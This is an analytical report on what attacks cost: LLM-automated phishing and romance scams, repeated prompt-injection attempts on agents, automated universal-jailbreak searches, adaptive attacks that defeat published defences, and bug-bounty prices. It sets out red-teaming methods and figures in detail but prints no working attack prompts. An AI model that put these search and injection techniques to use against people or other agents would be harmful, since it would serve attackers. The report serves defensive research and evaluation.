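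Language models can do much of the work that used to make personalized deception expensive. Heiding and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, wrote a profile and composed a phishing email based on it. They divided 101 volunteers, recruited mainly around universities, into four groups. The share who clicked was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked. Using the models cost about four cents per automated email.

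Each group had only about 25 people, so these rates are rough. The volunteers had given their university and field of study and expected marketing emails based on that information, which probably made them easier to research and less suspicious than strangers. In comparing costs, Heiding and colleagues counted 30 minutes of the experts' labour per email, but the experts had sent one text, an invitation to a research project, to their whole group. They therefore got their 54% with much less labour per person, though one text would probably work less well on a larger and more varied audience.

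With those reservations, the table compares the cost per success for several kinds of attack. The spam figures use the price of $80 per million emails. The spear phishing figures use Heiding's estimates of 30 minutes per email by hand and one minute with automation, plus a few cents for software and sending. The lower figure in each range assumes a Russian wage, and the higher one assumes a US wage of $34.55 an hour.

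| Attack | What counts as success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam (Kanich and colleagues) | Visit to the site | $2.64 |
| Pharmacy spam | Visit to the purchase page | $993 |
| Spam with a link to a harmful program | Running the program | $14–$21 |
| Spear phishing by hand (Heiding and colleagues) | Click | $5.06–$31.89 |
| Automated spear phishing | Click | $0.26–$1.16 |

Automation cuts the cost of a click by a factor of about 19 at the Russian wage and 27 at the US wage. It also makes a click from a personalised email cheaper than a visit from mass spam, although the spam, unlike the researchers' emails, had to get past filters designed to block it.

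Whether the attacker makes money depends on what a click is worth. Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that the average payment is $136, which makes a click worth about $3.20. At that value, spear phishing by hand loses money at either wage, and automated spear phishing makes money at both. But 2.35% is the median rate at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers. At the lowest rate they considered, 0.6%, a click is worth 82 cents, and an automated attacker paying US wages would lose money too. Heiding and colleagues also left out the labour of turning a click into a payment.

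Building the tool is a fixed cost. Heiding and colleagues valued their 260 hours of development at $16,120, which a low-wage attacker would recover after targeting 10,213 people at the 2.35% rate, or 54,123 at the 0.6% rate. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old, so these figures are best treated as 2024 prices.

These savings narrow the cost gap between attacking people and attacking agents, which the argument about agents relies on, because an automated attempt on a person now costs cents. Automation may also make reporting less effective. Lain's group measured the size of real campaigns by searching for emails similar to the reported ones, which is harder if software writes a different email for every employee. Heiding and colleagues expected such varied emails to get past filters that look for known malicious content.

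Defenders can automate too. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and none of the 18 legitimate ones. That is too few legitimate emails to estimate reliably how often such a filter would block ordinary mail.

Newer studies don't always measure success on real targets. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a 2026 study of emails based on public social media data, asked people to rate how suspicious the emails looked. Measuring whether the attacks worked would have meant trying them on their intended targets, which the study avoided for ethical reasons.

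Gressel and colleagues measured compliance in a simulated romance scam. For a week, 22 volunteers texted two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more, and one called it "a very good listener".

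The comparison probably makes the agent look better than it would against real scammers, because the human partners had only six hours of training. Real scammers have months of practice and face threats of violence if they miss their quotas. The two partners also recommended different apps, one a puzzle game and the other a productivity tool. Still, the trial gives some idea of the labour involved. Volunteers were supposed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. If the human partners spent the same time, they worked nearly ten hours per success.

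Scam operations have only partly adopted AI. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages that a person then pasted into the chat. A few operations were testing whether one worker could use it to handle several victims at once, but none had automated the whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to the models. The researchers expect senior staff to keep handling the final stage even where software takes over the early conversations, since a mistake at that stage can waste weeks of work on a victim.

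## What happens when an attack on a model is repeated

The employers in these phishing studies spaced their test emails weeks apart. Researchers can attack a language model hundreds of times in a row, because software delivers the attacks and checks the results. Their measurements bear on the first two premises of the argument: that an attacker loses little by failing and the target keeps no memory of the attempt, and that the attacker's overall chance of success therefore grows with each attempt.

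### An early experiment

In January 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published the results of its repeated attempts to hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The agent worked in AgentDojo, a test environment from ETH Zurich with simulated tools for email, travel, messaging and banking. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average across the five hijacking tasks. When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

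The rise shows that repetition helps, but 80% is surprisingly low. If every attempt had a 57% chance, the odds of failing 25 times in a row would be less than one in a billion. Some of the attacks must therefore have had almost no chance, however often the staff tried them. The average would be 80% if, for example, four of five tasks always succeeded eventually and the fifth never did.

CAISI found large differences between the tasks. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script usually worked. The ransom task rarely succeeded, probably in part because the agent had to complete several harmful steps in a row: emailing out five files, deleting the originals and sending a demand for money.

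A better attack raised the success rate more than repetition did. In the separate test with the UK AI Security Institute, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack written for this model 81% of the time. To reach 81% by repeating the old attack, an attacker would need 15 attempts if all the targets were equally hard, and more if they weren't.

In 2024, researchers repeated jailbreaks thousands of times and found that success followed a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues later attributed this pattern to the number of very hard requests.

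### Why the curve flattens

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with a system card, a report of its own tests and some by outsiders. The card included a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Attacks on rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded more often, up to 92% of the time.

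If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success in every test case, attacks would succeed in 38% of cases within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The first prediction is slightly too high and the second is far too high. Most of the shortfall arises after the tenth attempt. Attacks succeeded during the next 90 attempts in only 44% of the cases that had survived the first ten. That is about 0.65% per attempt, roughly a seventh of the success rate on the first attempt.

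Differences in difficulty between cases can explain this entire shortfall. The table below includes two hypothetical mixes of cases that both match the measurements closely. In mix A, 7.5% of attempts succeed in 63% of cases, and none succeed in the rest. In mix B, 8% of attempts succeed in 58% of cases, and 0.13% succeed in the other 42%.

| Attempts | Measured | All cases alike | Mix A | Mix B |
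|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | – | over 99.9% | 63% | 89% |

In mix A, more than a third of cases are permanently safe from this attacker, while in mix B a patient attacker eventually succeeds in most cases. A defender can't tell which mix they face from three measurements that stop at 100 attempts.

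The model retains nothing between sessions, so the attacker's chance against any particular case stays the same on every attempt. The flattening therefore also doesn't show that the model was becoming more resistant, though a target that remembered each failed attack would produce a similar curve.

With each failure, an attacker can infer that the case is less likely to be one that ever gives way. In mix A, that chance is only about 3% after 50 failures. An attacker who would accept any victim should therefore give up early and try another, where the first attempt has a 4.7% chance of success. A hundred attempts on a hundred different cases would bring 4.7 successes on average, while a hundred attempts on one case would have a 63% chance of breaking into it. Persistence makes most sense for an attacker who wants one particular target, and that attacker faces the flattened curve.

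The difficulty of a test case also depends on the attacks used. If an attacker's hundred texts are all variations on three tricks, and those tricks fail on a test case, all hundred texts will fail. The curve will look flat until somebody thinks of a fourth trick. A measured curve therefore describes one collection of attacks against one model, and any apparent safety may only reflect the limits of that collection.

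The next model in the series, Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026. VentureBeat reported from the model's card that a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface. Within 200 attempts, at least one injection succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In one coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

The two higher percentages match 11 and 8 cases out of 14, the number of cases in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If every attempt in every case had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 20 attempts 98% of the time. But in three of the 14 cases, the attacks apparently still failed after 200 attempts, even without the safeguards.

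### Current models on the benchmark

Gray Swan has since replaced the benchmark. The newer version draws on attacks from public competitions, from which the firm selected 1,804 that had worked across several models. They cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical computer use, with harmful goals such as leaking private data or making unintended payments. Anthropic published these results in September 2026:

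| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (strongest rival) | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other rivals | – | – | 24–53% |

Fable 5.1's score comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%. At that rate, the formula for independent attempts predicts 0.7% within ten attempts and just over 1% within 15, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. The scenarios still varied in difficulty, with 15 attempts succeeding 4.1% of the time in graphical computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. When successes are this rare, 15 attempts are too few for those differences to pull the overall result noticeably below the formula. Opus 5 and Fable 5, which have higher rates, already fall somewhat short of it at 15 attempts.

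The formula still gives an upper limit, because differences in difficulty can only lower the curve. At an average of 0.07% per attempt, 100 attempts could succeed in at most about 7% of cases. That limit is rough, because a second run of the same test might easily produce two or ten successes instead of five.

By the same reasoning, if attacks on a model succeed 24% of the time within 15 attempts, at least 1.8% of single attempts must succeed. For a model at 53%, the minimum is 4.9%. Fifteen attempts on Fable 5.1 were therefore less likely to succeed than a single attempt on most of its rivals. An attacker would need roughly 1,400 attempts per success against Fable 5.1, but at most about 55 against a model at 24% and 20 against one at 53%. On this evidence, the choice of model affects how hard an attack is far more than the number of attempts a defender allows does.

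The comparison may favor the other models, because Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their special protections against injection and reached the others through their public services, which may have had some. A more serious limitation is that nobody wrote these attacks for Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports only models that the competitors had not targeted, because targeted models typically do worse. An attacker who studies Fable 5.1 should therefore expect to do better than 0.07%.

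Later in September, Anthropic reported that its newer Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its card, though it is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 remained less resistant than Anthropic's larger models on the Gray Swan benchmark, with most of its remaining weakness in graphical computer use. No developer has stopped injections altogether. The security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark built on long office tasks.

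### What a single score leaves out

Most developers don't publish enough data to show how an attack's success rate changes with repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic reported this. OpenAI gave a single score for resistance to known attacks, and Google published no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini models.

OpenAI's more recent figures have the same gap. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which arrive in outside content, and scored 99.99% against direct attacks. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes the same pattern for an earlier model, which had few failures when attacks came through the chat and more when they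 came through tools and external content.

A score of 97.13% means that 2.87% of the attacks worked. If every attempt on every test case had a 2.87% chance of working, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. If the model always failed on the same 2.87% of cases and never on the others, 100 attempts at a case would do no better than one. The published score is consistent with both possibilities and anything in between, so we can infer very little from it about how often an attacker who can keep trying would succeed.

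### The same model, two different scores

Opus 4.5's 63% is for 100 attempts and Fable 5.1's 1.0% is for 15, and they come from different benchmarks, so the two figures can't be read as a single trend. Gray Swan's older benchmark went out of use because Claude models had come close to a perfect score on it, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

Scores also shift between versions of the same benchmark, and a few new scenarios can evidently double a model's score without any change in the model. In Opus 5's own card, from July 2026, attacks on the model succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In the September card, the figure is 4.8%. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. If the old scenarios had kept their average and each scenario counted equally, the nine new ones would have had to average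 about 13.5%.

The adaptive coding tests, in which the attacker has practised beforehand, show an even larger jump. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the June card for Fable 5, gives that model's rate as 0.41% of attempts. In September it was 9.70%. Most of the September answers came from an older model, Opus 4.8, which takes over when a separate safety filter blocks a request. Opus 4.8's rate in the June card was only 2.09%, so its use can't fully explain the rise, and the attacker or the set-up must have changed as well.

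Gray Swan also found that some of its earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had mistakenly let the model reason before acting. The September card uses the corrected settings, so comparisons within that card are more reliable than comparisons with older cards.

### When the attacker has practised

The benchmark replays a fixed collection of attacks. To imitate a more determined attacker, Gray Swan built Shade, an automated tool that learns from experience which injections work. The firm trained Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios.

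It made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Half of the tests added injection probes, which check what a tool returns and flag anything that resembles a hidden instruction before the model acts on it. A later version of Shade was trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1, along with the number of scenarios the formula predicts if all 40 are equally hard.

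| Attacker | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios predicted | Scenarios actually breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade | No | 9.26% | 40 | 31 |
| Earlier Shade | Yes | 2.05% | 39 | 18 |
| Later Shade | No | 56.87% | 40 | 38 |
| Later Shade | Yes | 12.80% | 40 | 36 |

The formula again predicts too much success. Even without probes, the earlier attacker failed all 200 attempts in nine scenarios. But the table also shows that a low success rate per attempt can be misleading. With probes, 98% of the earlier attacker's attempts failed, yet it still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios.

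The same success rate per attempt can leave very different numbers of scenarios breached. Suppose that 40 of the 8,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 0.5%. There could be one success in each of the 40 scenarios, so that an attacker with 200 tries at each breaches them all, or all 40 successes could be in a single scenario, with every attempt on the other 39 failing.

In the computer-use tests, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded five times against Opus 5 (0.18% of attempts), always in the same scenario, and twice against Fable 5.1 (0.07%), in two different scenarios. Fable 5.1 had the lower success rate, but attacks succeeded in more scenarios. Anthropic rightly treats a difference this small as noise, but it illustrates why both the success rate and the number of vulnerable scenarios are necessary. A company with one agent doing one job cares about the rate for that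 job, whereas a company that uses agents for everything needs to know how many of its jobs are open to attack.

The probes cut the rate per attempt to less than a quarter against both versions of Shade. They had a smaller effect on the number of breached scenarios, which fell from 31 to 18 against the earlier version and only from 38 to 36 against the later one.

A strong attack needs far fewer than 200 attempts. Suppose that probes divide every success rate by 4.5. In a scenario where half of attempts used to succeed, 11% now do, and at least one success in 200 attempts is still practically certain. In a scenario with a 1% success rate, the rate drops to 0.22%, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts drops from 87% to 36%. Probes of this kind protect well where attacks were already weak. Elsewhere, they make an attacker need about 4.5 times as many attempts per success on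 average, assuming that failed attempts have no other consequences for the attacker.

All of Fable 5.1's failures in the coding tests came from the older model that takes over blocked requests, so the figures describe the product people use more than the new model itself. Anthropic also calls the test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target or make so many attempts without being noticed.

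With those qualifications, the comparison between the two versions of Shade is the most informative part of the test. The scenarios, models and number of attempts stayed the same, and only the attacker improved. The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, which means the earlier attacker needed about 37 attempts per success and the later one about 1.1. Opus 5 was much harder to attack than Fable 5 for the earlier Shade (2.68% versus 9.70%) but slightly easier for the later one (90.93% versus 86.87%).

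The success rate p is therefore not a fixed property of a model, though the second premise can suggest that it is. The chance of at least one success still rises with repeated attempts, but more slowly than the simple formula predicts. An attacker may often do better to improve the attack than to spend the same effort on 30 more attempts.

Where the model was weakest also depended on the attacker. On the fixed benchmark, Fable 5.1 was weakest in graphical computer use and almost immune in coding. The earlier Shade reversed this pattern, breaching 31 of 40 coding scenarios and two of 14 in computer use. A defender who used only the benchmark to decide where to allow agents might have chosen the wrong setting.

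### Attacks through the browser

A third set of tests covers agents that browse the web. Professional red teamers, who attack systems to test them, first developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then prepared 110 environments with these attacks and gave an attacker ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) on Fable 5.1 succeeded.

With ten attempts in each environment, the attack succeeded at least once in ten environments. It worked about three times out of ten in those environments and never in the other hundred. If all the environments had been equally hard to attack, it would have succeeded at least once in about 26. Repetition still mattered, because a single attempt in each environment would have produced only about three successes.

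None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded against a setting called auto mode, which combines the injection probes with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. This is a good result, but it can't exclude a small risk. The attempts came in groups of ten on the same environments, so the number of environments is the better guide. A product that was vulnerable in 2% of environments would still have about a one in nine chance of passing all 110. The attacks also dated from an older model, and nobody had adapted them to the new safeguards.

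### What the attempts cost

These tests measure the number of attempts but not their cost, so they leave open the part of the first premise that concerns money. Model prices give some idea of the cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An injector who practises on a private copy of an agent pays these prices, or a subscription. At the listed prices, a practice run with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 20 cents, and 200 runs cost $40. Long tasks would cost more, because the software resends the growing record of the task to the model at each step.

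The roughly 1,400 attempts per success in the benchmark would cost about $285 at the same 20 cents each. A success at the later Shade's rate of 56.87% would cost 35 cents, plus the cost of training the attacker. Neither sum would deter a criminal with a valuable target, though $285 per victim would rule out many of the mass attacks that Herley described.

The victim usually pays to run the model during the real attack. Willison describes a public challenge in which people made about 6,000 attempts to get an email agent to reveal a secret. The agent ran on Opus 4.6 and was instructed never to disclose passwords or run commands because of anything in an email. Nobody succeeded. Processing the attempts cost about $500 in tokens, or about eight cents each, while the senders paid almost nothing.

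If all 6,000 attempts had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 0.05%. Yet 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against the same model when it operated a computer's graphical interface. The challenge may be one of the hard cases that flatten the curves, because one agent guarded one secret under explicit rules. It shows that thousands of low-effort attempts can all fail, but not how a better attack would have fared. Willison still advises against using agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

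## Automated search and the price of a reusable attack

In Gray Swan's 200-attempt tests, the attacker that had practised longest succeeded far more often than the others, but the results don't include the cost of that practice. The third premise implies that this fixed cost, F, is low when software does the searching.

The AI safety research organisation FAR.AI gave a price for such a search in *AI Security Leaderboard*, its July 2026 study of universal jailbreaks, which are the most reusable kind.

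### How FAR.AI searched

The researchers started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks combine in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. Each combination is a template that can carry any request.

FAR.AI tested these 1,500 candidates with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each one on eight requests per area. Candidates that worked on at least half were tried on 24 more requests with the same pass mark, and those that passed again were tried on all 72. A candidate counted as universal if it worked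 on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

The average cost is the random search's total cost on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The averages imply totals of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true averages may be a little lower, because the language models that judged the replies missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers recognised.

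Repeating requests without a jailbreak was much less effective. FAR.AI also sent each of the 360 requests ten times this way. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

### What the price includes

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, not 63. FAR.AI therefore also modelled an attacker who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first one that proves reliable. Five factors determine what this attacker pays:

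- the price of each query
- how often candidates succeed
- how much the successful candidates differ from each other
- how many tests it takes to be sure that a candidate is reliable
- how well the attacker avoids wasting tests on hopeless candidates

In simplified form, the cost is

price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried per success × correction for near-duplicates.

The modelled attacker screens each candidate with eight queries and gives only the promising ones a full test of 103 queries. If a share s of candidates pass the screen, it uses an average of 8 + 95s queries per candidate. With s = 0.1, that is 17.5 queries instead of 103. The correction for near-duplicates is 1 if the successful candidates share no distinctive building blocks, and it grows as they share more.

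By this measure, a universal jailbreak for a single area other than biology costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skips the screen pays five to eleven times as much. These estimates assume that the attacker faces no consequences for sending so many queries. When a model's weights are not public, the queries go to the provider's own service, so the automated search is not private.

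In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. Gemini's provider blocked at least 97% of plain biology requests before the model could answer, compared with under 3% in the other areas, so a separate filter probably explains Gemini's resistance in biology. But such filters can't fully explain resistance, because OpenAI's service blocked fewer than 12% of plain requests about chemical weapons and explosives, and still no universal jailbreak worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in either area.

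These prices cover queries but not labour. FAR.AI says they are absolute prices only for an attacker who already has its tools, and are otherwise useful for comparing models. Someone had to collect and adapt the building blocks, write the search software and check that the automatic judges worked. Heiding's estimate for building a phishing tool implied a rate of $62 an hour. At that rate, one 40-hour week costs $2,480, almost nine times the average price for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Labour may therefore be most of F for the first jailbreak. It matters less for later ones because the same tools work on the next model.

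### When the search finds nothing

Where no candidate worked, FAR.AI gives a lower bound of $14,200 per area. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 random picks would all fail is (1 − 0.003)^1000, or about 5%. After 1,000 failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% work. An attacker who picks at random from the same pool should then expect to try at least 333 combinations before finding one that works, and the bound is the cost of testing that many.

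This is good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are much harder to jailbreak by this method than the other two models. A jailbreak could cost far more than $14,200, and perhaps no combination works at all.

The price could also be lower for an attacker who searches differently. If 0.3% of the 100 million combinations worked, there would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and a better-guided search might find one sooner. The bound also can't be used to rank the models it covers. It is $14,200 for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and biology on Grok 4.5 because it reflects the size and cost of the search, not how close the candidates came to working.

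FAR.AI also left out all methods that adapt to the target's replies, because running them for so many candidates and requests would have cost too much. It notes that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Leaving them out therefore matters most for the two models on which the search found nothing.

### What an expert adds

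On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's candidates therefore succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. If each candidate cost the same to test, the average price would fall to about $5 on Grok and $11 on Gemini. The actual drop would be smaller because promising candidates go through more tests and the expert also has to be paid.

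The expert found no new kinds of weakness. The expert's success rates closely tracked those of the random search across the ten combinations of the two vulnerable models and five areas (rank correlation 0.93). The expert mostly reused a small set of building blocks that had often worked and left out those that seldom help. Software could probably learn to do the same, because the random trials show which blocks raise the success rate. The expert's 500 candidates failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where random search had also found nothing useful.

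### Searches that adapt to the target

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested the kind of adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out. The study began with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 and later added Claude Fable 5.1. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to malware, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was.

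In the strongest attack, a second language model wrote several versions of a request, kept the most promising and rewrote them based on the target's replies. This attack succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5, without a human expert. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded in at most 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts per model.

The attack allowed three rounds of rewriting, and just over half of its successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round. Another attack allowed up to 12 rewrites, and its successes against Opus 4.8 were concentrated in the first two. Franco concludes that extra rounds help an attacker little. This resembles the flattening seen under plain repetition, but three or 12 rounds are too few to rule out that a much longer search would find something new.

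Each of these attacks also adapts to a single request, so it can't be reused the way FAR.AI's can. The adaptive search got Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.4% of cybersecurity requests, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model in any area. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, but it suggests that jailbreaking a model once is far easier than finding a text that jailbreaks it repeatedly.

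A new release is not always harder to attack. When the attacking model rephrased a request once to make it more persuasive, it succeeded on 0.42% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.63% of requests to Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Attacks on proposed defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections show the same pattern of early success. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one model trained to ignore injections, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

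Nasr and colleagues counted the queries their automated search needed to find its first successful prompt injection. The median ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. At the 20 cents per practice run assumed earlier, running the target would cost between $2.60 and $22, plus the cost of the model that writes the attacks. None of the added defences raised a model's median by more than about 3.5 times, although the medians leave out scenarios where the search failed. The defence that stopped the search most often also cut one model's success at ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%. The models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, are now old, so the results are better evidence about the defences than about current prices.

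The search could make 800 queries per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. It succeeded in 69% of 29 scenarios that were also used in a competition with over 500 participants. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29, so the plateau was a limit of the search method. The comparison favours the people, since many of them attempted each scenario and the search had a single run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios, and only one of them did better than the search, succeeding in 75%.

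### Thousands of copies of one attack

An automated search can produce thousands of successful attacks that all exploit the same weakness. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) brought this problem to a wider audience in November. The finding comes from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared two automated tools for writing prompt injections. Both tools attacked a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. One succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

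He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model to resist the first collection and another to resist the second. They attacked both copies with three methods not used in training either one. The strongest method hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of test tasks, and the other copy in only 27.5%. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or another training method.

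This part of the evidence is thin. With only 40 test tasks, the main result is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the other three comparisons differ by one or two tasks each. Zorz points out that the researchers had also chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the untrained model.

A more direct test supports the explanation better. He and colleagues used a language model to sort the working attacks by strategy, ignoring differences in wording, and measured how well the strategies found so far accounted for a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the tool with the smaller collection, the score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.2. For the other, it stopped rising after the first two of nine stages. Both tools kept finding working attacks after that, but mostly by rewording old strategies. When the researchers rewarded a tool for finding new strategies, the score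 reached about 0.6.

A count of working attacks is a poor guide to how many weaknesses a model has. FAR.AI's expert reused favourite building blocks, so the 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 probably overlap a good deal. FAR.AI's modelled prices correct for this overlap, but the simple averages of $58 and $278 do not.

Duplication among attacks is more of a problem for defenders than for attackers, since an attacker needs only one weakness. It would still hurt an attacker who kept a thousand attacks in reserve and lost them all to one repair. Defenders can also automate the search for variety. One research team trained models on its more varied collection of attacks. Against these models, attackers who adapted over about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 test tasks. The training method was also new, so variety may not explain the whole result.

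### Bounties and testing hours

A second indication of the price comes from bug bounties, the rewards AI companies pay outsiders for finding and reporting flaws. In July OpenAI (2026) raised its bounty for a universal biology jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 from $25,000 to $50,000.

An earlier programme, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered more for one reusable prompt than for a set of prompts that did the same job. The first single prompt to get the model to answer all ten test questions would earn $25,000, while the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would earn $10,000.

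The reward a company offers for a jailbreak doesn't measure what it costs to find one. A researcher with a one-in-five chance of winning $50,000 would lose money on average by spending more than $10,000 on the attempt. The biology programme also admits only approved applicants, who must sign a confidentiality agreement, so it excludes many people who might find a jailbreak more cheaply. OpenAI may have raised the reward to $50,000 because jailbreaks have become harder to find, or because it now worries more about them.

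OpenAI's general bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading companies, Kahn (2026) reported in October in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Nasr and colleagues offered much less in their 2025 competition, with $14,600 in ranked prizes and another $200 for the shortest working attack on each challenge. Those prizes were enough to attract successful attacks on every defence the competition tested.

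According to HEAL Security, Anthropic said that outside bounty hunters spent over 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, we could use the reasoning behind FAR.AI's bound to say with 95% confidence that a universal jailbreak takes at least 330 hours on average, or about $21,000 of work at $62 an hour. But some hours of testing are more productive than others, and one unusually skilled person might need far fewer.

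HEAL Security also reports that, within days of the release, a well-known red-teamer announced a way past Fable 5's safeguards and published some of the resulting answers. These few answers do not establish that the method was universal, but they do show that a long search that finds no universal jailbreak is little evidence about whether narrower ones exist.

An attacker without special skill or luck would probably have to spend tens of thousands of dollars to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models, if finding one is possible at all. That is too much for most individuals who want a single answer, but much less of an obstacle for a group that can reuse the attack many times before the provider blocks it.

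### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

All these prices are based on the assumption that the attacker gets something worth having, but jailbreaks vary a good deal in what they provide. Anthropic notes that some unlock only minor misbehaviour while others unlock a wide range of harmful outputs, and that developers have no agreed way to describe the difference. Even a jailbreak that unlocks everything may make the model worse at its work, for instance because it has to decode a disguised question before answering.

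*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gave this loss its name and a definition. The tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears when a jailbreak succeeds:

(normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy.

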